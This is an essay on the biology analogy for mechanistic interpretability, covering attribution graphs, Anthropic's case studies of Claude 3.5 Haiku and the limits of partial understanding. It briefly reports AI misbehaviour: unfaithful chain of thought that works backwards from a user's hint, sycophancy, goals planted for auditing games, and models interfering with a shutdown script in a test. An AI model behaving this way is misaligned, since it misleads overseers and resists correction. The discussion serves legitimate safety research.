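# The biology analogy for AI interpretability, and whether partial understanding is enough for safety

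## The argument from biology and the skepticism it answers

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes of a network's behaviour in its parts, as a physiologist looks for the cause of a heartbeat in the tissues of the heart. Much of the motive is safety. Developers mostly rely on behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs alone, and a model that had learned to deceive its testers might pass. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared such tests with asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers may teach you something but you would not rely on them.

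People disagree about whether anyone can understand networks of this size well enough to help. Skeptics argue that the networks are too complex to reverse-engineer. Defenders of the field often respond by comparing it to biology. They point out that nobody has ever fully explained a living cell, yet what biologists do know about cells saves lives.

### What is inside a trained network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a large number of multiplications and additions. The fixed numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and the numbers it computes at each stage for a particular input are called activations. A neuron is a single unit whose activation changes with the input.

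No one chooses a neural network's weights by hand. Training begins with random values, runs the model on a large body of text, and after each batch shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This procedure, called gradient descent, can be written in a few lines, but the model it produces contains billions of weights. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the instruction that causes a given behaviour, and another programmer can read it. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that neural networks are grown more than they are built. Anyone with the model's file can read every weight, but nothing in the file explains what the weights do.

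Most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Early work on image models had encouraged the hope that each neuron stood for one thing, since some neurons responded to cars and others to wheels. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron takes part in several. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the stored concepts as almost perpendicular directions in the space of activations. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, which are good enough when only a few concepts are active at once. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons with letters of the alphabet, which rarely mean anything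 until they combine.

A feature is a pattern of activations that seems to stand for one concept, though researchers have not settled the definition. Williams and colleagues complain that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing outside it that the pattern represents, such as a bridge or a curve. Of the two, experimenters can access only the pattern inside the model.

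The best-known tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million at most about 3% of the total. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that features from sparse autoencoders are not the only way to divide up a model's activity.

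A list of features doesn't explain how they work together, so researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In one image model, for instance, a car detector combines the output of detectors that respond to wheels in the lower part of the picture with other visual signals. For language models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They compute each graph from an approximate copy of the model with more readable parts, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model.

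Researchers test such a hypothesis by changing activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. Suppressing a feature is called ablation, and strengthening one is called steering. Anthropic once steered a Golden Gate Bridge feature so strongly that Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. These interventions matter because a network can contain information that plays no part in its behaviour, and detecting the information does not show whether the network uses it. Hu and colleagues point out that even when an intervention shows that a component affects the behaviour, several accounts of what the component computes may fit the result.

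### The case against

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) contains the fullest statement of the skeptical view. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so he takes the dangers of AI seriously. He and Laura Hiscott think the field has picked the wrong kind of object to take apart.

Their general argument is about complex systems, meaning ones with huge numbers of parts and many weak, nonlinear connections among them. Such systems have properties that a handful of the same parts would not have. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Neural networks became powerful by becoming complex in this sense, which also made them opaque. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a driver often cannot say why he took one parking space and not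 the one beside it, because many small, mostly unconscious influences went into the choice. If human decisions often have no short explanation, it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could understand.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph of explanation, about as much as a person can keep in mind while working with it, takes up less than a kilobyte, or a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, somebody could have built a model orders of magnitude smaller to do the same thing. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They also warn that a summary is likely to leave out the rare cases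 where the risks are.

They also cite disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, appeared to have a clear meaning on one dataset but a different meaning on another. A team at Google DeepMind spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later deprioritized sparse autoencoders after finding that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns on a decade of work "roughly nonexistent" and would rather begin from patterns across many neurons than from circuits.

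The list is a fair warning, because researchers repeatedly believed an explanation before testing it on a second dataset or format. It best supports a demand for harder tests. It is weaker evidence that there are no mechanisms to find, since poor interpretability methods would have produced the same failures.

### The reply from biology

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah collected parallels between the two fields and likened researchers who look inside networks to early anatomists performing the first dissections. Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic compares its tools to the microscope, which revealed cells before anyone had a theory of them. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire cites progress on biological systems as evidence that complex systems can be understood with the right tools. The Stanford linguist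 Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), writes that biologists seem undaunted by a harder project and that AI researchers "should be as ambitious".

None of them lays the argument out step by step. Assembled from their writings, it goes like this:

1. Evolution and training both follow simple rules, and both produce intricate mechanisms that nobody designed.
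2. Biologists have gained knowledge of evolved mechanisms that is good enough to act on, without a complete account of any cell.
3. A neural network is easier to study than a cell.
4. Partial knowledge of neural networks can therefore be good enough to act on too, and in particular it can serve safety.

A complete reverse engineering of a network would explain all its behaviour in terms of its parts. Partial understanding is tested knowledge of some of a system's mechanisms while the others remain unknown. According to the argument from biology, nobody has a complete account of a network, but this doesn't matter much.

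Proponents of the biology analogy develop the parallel between evolution and training most. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes gradient descent, like natural selection, as a simple process that gives rise to beauty and complexity. Lindsey and colleagues open their paper with the same comparison. It supports working as natural historians do, describing particular specimens or mechanisms closely before there is a general theory, but it does not show that the specimens will make sense. Olah asked readers of his 2021 note to take its analogies with a big grain of salt. Lindsey and colleagues compare features with cells but immediately warn that features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined.

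Biology has succeeded partly because living things share much of their machinery, so work on yeast or mice can bear on human patients. Neural networks may not have as much in common. In 2020, Olah and his collaborators asked whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins. They use the term "universality" for the idea that different networks share features and circuits, and whether they do is an empirical question. Many features recur across image models, and in 2023 Olah thought universality would probably hold at least to some extent. If it mostly fails, researchers will have to start again with each important new model, and companies release new models often.

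The premise that networks are easier to study than cells seems the safest, although one of the reasons given for it is poor. Potts calls networks closed, deterministic systems "that we designed and built ourselves". People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but training produced the mechanisms, and the parallel with evolution depends on that. Ho gives a better reason, which is that biologists have to rely on imperfect measurements, whereas a researcher with a network's weights can measure any activation and repeat any experiment, given enough computing power. This access lets researchers test ideas faster, but they still have to come up with the ideas.

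The comparison with biology is most strained when it is extended to safety. A doctor with partial knowledge usually starts with a patient who is visibly ill. But the safety researcher's worst case is hidden dangerous cognition, meaning internal reasoning or goals that could lead to serious harm and do not show in the model's ordinary outputs.

### Must an explanation be as big as the model?

The argument so far does not address the terabytes, and part of the point about size can be proved. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a model f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than K(f) must contain some error. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a program for computing f that is shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction. So a perfect explanation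 is at least as complex as the model, where the model's complexity means the length of its shortest equivalent program, not the size of its file.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that if a model predicts its data as well as possible, a complete and faithful explanation of it cannot be shorter than a limit set by the complexity of the true probabilities in the data. Replacing neural networks with a tidier technology would not remove this limit if the replacement predicted equally well. According to the paper, this simple bound does not establish how length trades off against accuracy in models whose predictions fall short of the best possible.

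Both results, however, are about explanations that reproduce the model's output on every input. An explanation of one behaviour, such as how a model closes brackets, needs to cover only the parts of the model that produce it. The objection from compression therefore holds against complete reverse engineering but not against partial understanding, as long as the parts behind one behaviour are a small fraction of the model.

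There is now some evidence that it can be. At Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a small language model with 67 million parameters. They rewrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of very simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations (v) and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones (u). They then trained the decomposition so that as few pieces as possible were necessary for any given token, and so that removing the unnecessary ones, in any combination, would leave the output alone. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use across the whole model. On average 205 of them, or 2.1%, were necessary at any one position in the text.

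Training can make the relevant part of a model even smaller. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, in models trained to have few connections, the circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. These circuits were enough to perform the tasks, and deleting only them severely damaged performance. This is good evidence that models built to have small mechanisms do have them, and a hint that ordinary models spread the same work more widely.

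The Goodfire decomposition is only a partial answer. It loses accuracy: when Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on only the pieces marked as necessary, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces marked as unnecessary can also affect the output. After 20 steps, a search for the most damaging combination of them to remove found one that changed the output moderately. After 320 steps, it found combinations that wrecked the output. The model is also tiny by commercial standards, with 67 million parameters.

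Even if the method worked perfectly, a general account of what the model will do would have to cover all 10,000 pieces and their interactions, because the 205 pieces differ from one token to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build such an account by merging many local explanations, but they do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough to allow it. Olah hopes that the features of large models will fall into orderly families, though he offered this as speculation. A network with an enormous number of features might then be understandable through its structure, as a large database is.

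Explaining a behaviour also requires someone to choose it for study first. That is trivial for closing brackets, but researchers won't choose to study a goal they don't suspect. The mechanism behind such a goal would be easy to explain because it is small, but its size also makes it easy to overlook.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's remark about assumptions also holds up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a work sympathetic to the field, describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by a belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of this belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture that the field needs. The skeptics' charge that the field reduces everything to its smallest parts is weaker. Biologists describe mechanisms at many levels, from ion channels to organs, and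 Williams and colleagues see no reason why interpretability should not do the same.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"Partial knowledge can serve safety" could mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The claim that partial understanding is enough could mean that it teaches something useful, such as how a model does arithmetic or why a certain edit changes its tone. One well-tested mechanism would establish that.

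The claim that partial understanding is enough for safety could mean that it finds some dangers. Researchers could show this is possible with one clear case in which they looked inside a model and found a real harmful goal or concealed line of reasoning, preferably one that behavioural testing would have missed or found later. Potts, who is sympathetic to the field, wrote in August 2025 that he still had no such success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in diagnosing or fixing the problem. Researchers had by then run auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and other teams try to find it. Some of the winning teams made good use of interpretability tools, but the problem was artificial and the teams knew that something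 was wrong.

It could also mean that partial understanding rules dangers out, so that a developer whose search finds nothing can conclude that no danger is present. No number of successes is enough to show this. It depends on the method's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a problem that is present, and a researcher who has mapped an unknown fraction of a model will struggle to estimate that probability.

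The drugs and cures that make the biological argument appealing are mainly evidence that partial knowledge is useful, and a good diagnostic test is evidence that it can detect problems. Neither comes close to showing that a hidden danger is absent. Olah sketched how one might establish that a model will never lie or manipulate anyone, and he called the sketch vague and highly speculative. It starts from a complete set of the model's features, which is far more than biologists have ever had for a cell.

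## Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues, reports ten investigations, nearly all of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper is the main example of natural history applied to a language model. Each study takes one behaviour, often on one prompt, and describes what seems to produce it.

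### How the researchers draw an attribution graph

Language models like Claude 3.5 Haiku alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each position. Superposition makes these neurons hard to interpret, so Anthropic's researchers built a substitute for them.

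The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It receives what goes into the MLPs and tries to predict what comes out. A feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, write the predicted MLP output at the third layer, for example, as

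ŷ₃ = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + W₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers and each W is a matrix of learned weights that turns them into a contribution to layer three. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the real output, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which something like a hundred are active at any one token.

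The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get the replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. On an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, after the researchers had left out the easy ones. So for each prompt they study, they correct the copy by adding back, at every layer and position, the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the MLP's actual output. These corrections are called error nodes. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (the record of which positions drew information from which) at the values the original model had on that prompt.

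The corrected copy of the model produces exactly the same output as the original, but only because error nodes correct its mistakes. The copy may still compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

Freezing these parts has a mathematical benefit, which is that the remaining influences between features simply add up. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

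A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

the source's activation times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The target's total input is the sum of these terms over everything that feeds into it. Each term is one arrow in the attribution graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning deletes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. With the usual settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group features with similar roles by hand. This manual work involves a good deal of judgement and produces the paper's diagrams, which have only a handful of labelled boxes.

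To test a graph, the researchers intervene on groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They label and group the features before they see the results. Parts of the test are still weaker than they look. The intervention holds the earlier layers at set values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects there, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try an intervention at several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predict effects a few layers downstream reasonably well but are much worse at predicting effects many layers downstream.

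### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by inferring Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

The graph contained the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

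In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Crude damage to a network can easily spoil an answer, but it is very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features were inserted. Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

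The graph also had arrows running directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside two-step reasoning.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features for 100 prompts similar to the Dallas one. A group for the middle step appeared in 97 of them. Finding such a group is a weaker result than swapping it and getting Sacramento, but it makes it unlikely that the Dallas result was a fluke.

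The tool also has a known bias. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with a known mechanism. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented its multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, and the penalty that keeps features sparse encouraged this. The bias tends to hide intermediate steps, so it does not undermine the Texas result, where one was found, but it is a reason to distrust graphs that show none.

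### Rhymes chosen before the line

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The researchers also tried suppressing both words and injecting "green" at different tokens, one at a time, but this only had an effect at the line break. The features influenced the words before the rhyme too. They promoted "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit.

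In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at this point made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, a verse about a bot named Claude then included the line "who tried to be helpful and green". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacked the relevant features or Haiku does not always choose a rhyme in advance.

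Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Mostly they have not found it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In all three families, the probes did better on larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, which should change the model's rhyme if it relied on what was stored there. The rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B, in 63% of samples at the best layer. Every other model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break and kept drawing on the last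 word of the first line.

Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had used steering to find much the same in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and must shape the words before it so that it fits. Qwen3-14B met the standard on short sentences. When asked to name someone who handles financial records, it activated features for "accountant", which helped it choose "an" over "a". On couplets, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it.

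The results differ again in the smallest models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected rhyme words at the line break in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 sampled lines from one set of runs, the injected word became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin then replaced everything the model held at the line break with what it held at the same point in a poem with another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without intervention. He had to find his features by a different method from Anthropic's, and his models were perhaps hundreds of times smaller than Haiku. He presents the result as a limit on the original finding, not a refutation.

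These studies are consistent with what Lindsey and colleagues reported about Haiku, but they show that not all language models choose their rhymes at the line break. Size alone does not predict which models do, since a 27-billion-parameter Gemma does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. This weakens the hope that mechanisms found in one network will carry over to others.

### Arithmetic worked backwards from a hint

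The third study is about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Anyone overseeing a model would like to treat this text as a record of how the model reached that answer.

A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote out steps in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

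According to the graph, the model derived 0.8 from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for the 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5, and the model in effect divided 4 by 5 to get the intermediate value it needed. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755, so someone checking the steps might well have assumed that the model had calculated the cosine and rounded it to 0.8.

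For contrast, the researchers used a problem that Haiku can do, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model working from the square root of 64, and changing the user's suggested answer did not change the result. With the cosine, the reasoning arrived at whatever answer the user suggested.

That last comparison needs no access to the model's internals. Anyone who can prompt the model can change the hint and see the answer change with it, and earlier researchers had exposed unfaithful reasoning this way. The graph added the steps the model took from the hint to the answer, down to the division by 5. Those steps are useful to know, but behavioural testing could have caught the unfaithful reasoning without them.

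The graph also did not explain why the model used the hint at all, which is the question a safety researcher would most like answered. The answer presumably lies in how attention settled on the hint, which the method cannot show because it takes attention as given. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result before they looked. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes up their suggestion of a more general detector and applies circuit tracing to selected tokens of the written reasoning.

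### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published studies come from that quarter, and even these describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They present the studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context, and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample".

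Attention causes many of the graphs' failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks B as the correct option, without showing how the model settled on 1945. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

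The method can also fail on unusual text. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can affect the output. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and it answers a question about a famous person partly because features for familiar names switch them off.

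Two-digit addition is one of the few topics where researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input, all 10,000 pairs of numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that they had made many mistakes by labelling features from text examples. One feature that seemed to detect sums ending in 5 actually detects a 6 being added to a 9. They wondered how much worse the errors must be for features that represent dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal, which can't be checked this way.

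These gaps matter a good deal for safety. One of the ten studies traced a goal that other researchers had planted in a model, but the paper warns that if these methods find no problem in a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The transcoder does worst on strange and disguised inputs, which are the kind an attacker would use.

### Why describe before there is a theory?

The case for working like this goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and several colleagues, then at OpenAI. Interpretability researchers had no agreed way to judge results. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted to test explanations on users. *Zoom In* proposed the standards of natural science instead: researchers make empirical claims about particular networks, and others try to disprove them.

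The article recommended studying very small parts of a network, because it is very hard to make a true statement about the whole. One example was an image model that detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combines the two. Someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and his colleagues accepted that claims of this kind cover far less than the model's behaviour. They also made three speculative claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks, modelled on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells. They noted that one of Schwann's claims had turned out to be badly wrong.

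Google released BERT in 2018, and a 2020 survey by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky, *A Primer in BERTology*, covered more than 150 studies of it. Because so many language researchers studied the same model, they could check each other's work. But much of the research used probes, which can mislead by detecting information that a model doesn't use, such as the rhyme that some open models represent at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues have an advantage over most of that literature because they intervene on the model.

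Olah and his co-authors on the Haiku papers use "biology" to mean the study of particular mechanisms, as opposed to work on the tools for finding them. They expect better tools to replace their transcoders, but they study mechanisms in the meantime. Their main argument for this is that researchers have to think of a hypothesis before they can test it. A probe or another simple tool may be enough to test a good hypothesis. Coming up with one is the hard part, and they think it will get harder as models become more capable.

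Addition is the best example in these case studies. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit from a memorised table of digit sums. When asked how it did the sum, Haiku instead describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. The researchers searched for other texts that activate the feature for adding a 6 to a 9, and found astronomical tables and academic references. The feature was helping to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

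It is hard to imagine anyone deciding in advance to test whether a language model uses addition to date journal articles. Natural history is good for this kind of discovery. Lindsey and colleagues say they could not have guessed their other findings either, but they call this judgment subjective because they did not register predictions beforehand or run a blinded comparison. The best support for it is the rhyme study, where they had guessed the result and were wrong.

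Some researchers sympathetic to the biological approach want more than description. *Interpretability Through Two Lenses* argues that it needs a counterpart modelled on physics, which would look for general principles behind the messy features and circuits.

### Were the specimens too good?

Anthropic can be criticized for choosing its best examples, but that choice is reasonable when the goal is to show that a network can do something. One clear example is enough to show that a network can use "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin".

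The complaint has more force on the questions of how common such mechanisms are and how often the method would work on a problem nobody had picked for it. The estimate of a quarter is not much help with these, since it refers to the prompts the team happened to try, and the authors say it is difficult to quantify precisely. The 70% for injected rhymes is more useful because those 25 poems were a random sample.

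Rhyme may have been an unusually lucky choice for studying planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an exhaustive search through the features of small open models for other subjects where planning could be located in the same way. Computer code and cooking failed because neither had the distinct clusters of features that rhyme has. The paper attributes this to the frequency of poems and nursery rhymes on the web, which leads models to develop special features for sounds. Models may well plan their code too, in a form that these tools cannot detect.

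Attribution gave less impressive results in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analysed 57 mistakes that models had made on ordinary benchmarks for mathematics, programming and following instructions, and built detailed attribution graphs for 23 of them. Some patterns held across the cases, such as which layers mattered most. But the failures did not fall into clear types, which makes them harder to diagnose automatically.

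Automation could at least make the selection of cases visible. Besides their capital-city prompts, Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia passages and had a language model flag the ones that seemed worth human review. This still selects interesting cases, but from a known total. If researchers reported how many of the thousand held up under intervention, readers would have a figure that was not available from the Haiku paper.

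The charge of cherry-picking casts doubt on most of the conclusions people might draw about models in general, but not on the individual findings. Later work on rhymes showed that generalising from Claude 3.5 Haiku would have been wrong for most of the open models tested.

### Model biology at Google DeepMind

The approach has spread well beyond Anthropic. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how several groups rebuilt the attribution-graph method for open models, and in January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* ran a feature on researchers who study language models the way biologists study organisms. The most interesting adopters are at Google DeepMind, because they use the biological language but have given up much of the original ambition.

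In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. The team thinks interpretability's real successes so far have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", which is close to the argument from biology. But it is much less willing than Anthropic to treat description as worthwhile in itself. Lindsey and colleagues hold that a microscope is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. The DeepMind researchers reply, in effect, that it is easy to think you have discovered something when you haven't. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, and concluded afterwards that they had learned little from the accuracy scores about whether the autoencoders were useful.

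Their remedy is the proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but within a time limit and with a proxy task at the end as a check. One reader objected that Darwin could hardly have predicted how a theory of evolution would change the world, especially before he had the theory. This is a fair objection to making researchers predict a practical payoff before they begin, but a weaker one to the final check, which only tests whether they have found what they think they have found.

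The team led by Neel Nanda uses the term "model biology" for studying what drives a model's behaviour, by whatever means work. This often starts with something worrying that a model has already done. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wants interpretability to examine such cases and "tell us, should we be concerned or not".

In 2025, Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan investigated a test in which models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that it had found its instructions ambiguous and was trying to finish its task. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the interference stopped. As in careful natural history, they formed a hypothesis and tested it with an intervention, without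 examining any of the model's activations.

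## Gene knockouts and other tools with counterparts in neural networks

Biologists often find out what a gene does by disabling it and seeing what goes wrong, an experiment called a knockout. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they ablate a feature, a neuron or a whole layer. This is the closest parallel between the two fields, because researchers in both infer that a part was doing something if the system fails without it. In both fields, the result is harder to interpret when the system carries on as before.

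### Mice with normal muscles

In 1987, biologists discovered that the gene MyoD can turn a connective-tissue cell into a muscle cell, which suggested that it might be the master switch for muscle. Five years later, a group bred mice without the gene. Arnold and Braun (1996) report in *Targeted inactivation of myogenic factor genes reveals their role during mouse myogenesis* that these mice lived, reproduced and moved normally, and that their muscles looked normal down to the fine structure of the fibres.

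MyoD clearly does a job that this experiment alone does not reveal. In the mice without MyoD, a related gene, Myf-5, was more active than usual. Mice without Myf-5 also grew muscle, though it started late, and they died around birth because their ribs were incomplete. Mice without either gene had no skeletal muscle. They were born alive but could not move, and soon died. Later work showed that the Myf-5 mutation had also disturbed a neighbouring gene, Mrf4, so losing all skeletal muscle probably required disrupting three genes.

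Such cases are common. The review *Genetic compensation* reports that only 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory.

Organisms compensate for the loss of a gene's function in more than one way. Arnold and Braun think that MyoD normally suppresses Myf-5, so removing MyoD lifts that suppression. Zebrafish with certain mutations in a gene called *egfl7* look normal, but those in which researchers block production of the gene's protein have defective blood vessels. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, attribute this to how cells respond to faulty mRNA. Cells make protein from mRNA, which is a working copy of a gene. Some mutations produce faulty copies, which the cell destroys, and the debris switches on other genes with a similar sequence. Deleting the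 whole gene leaves no faulty copies to destroy, so the response never starts and the animal is worse off.

The mutant fish resisted the blocking reagent, which *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes as evidence that the reagent was not simply toxic. Even so, *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* warns that toxic or off-target effects often explain such differences, and that compensation can depend on the age of the fish.

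### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a language model and named it after the monster that grew new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual statements.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was how much the layer's output raised the logit of the model's preferred next token. (A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities.) The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's output had raised it. You would expect it to fall by at least as much, since removing a layer might also break the layers that depend on it.

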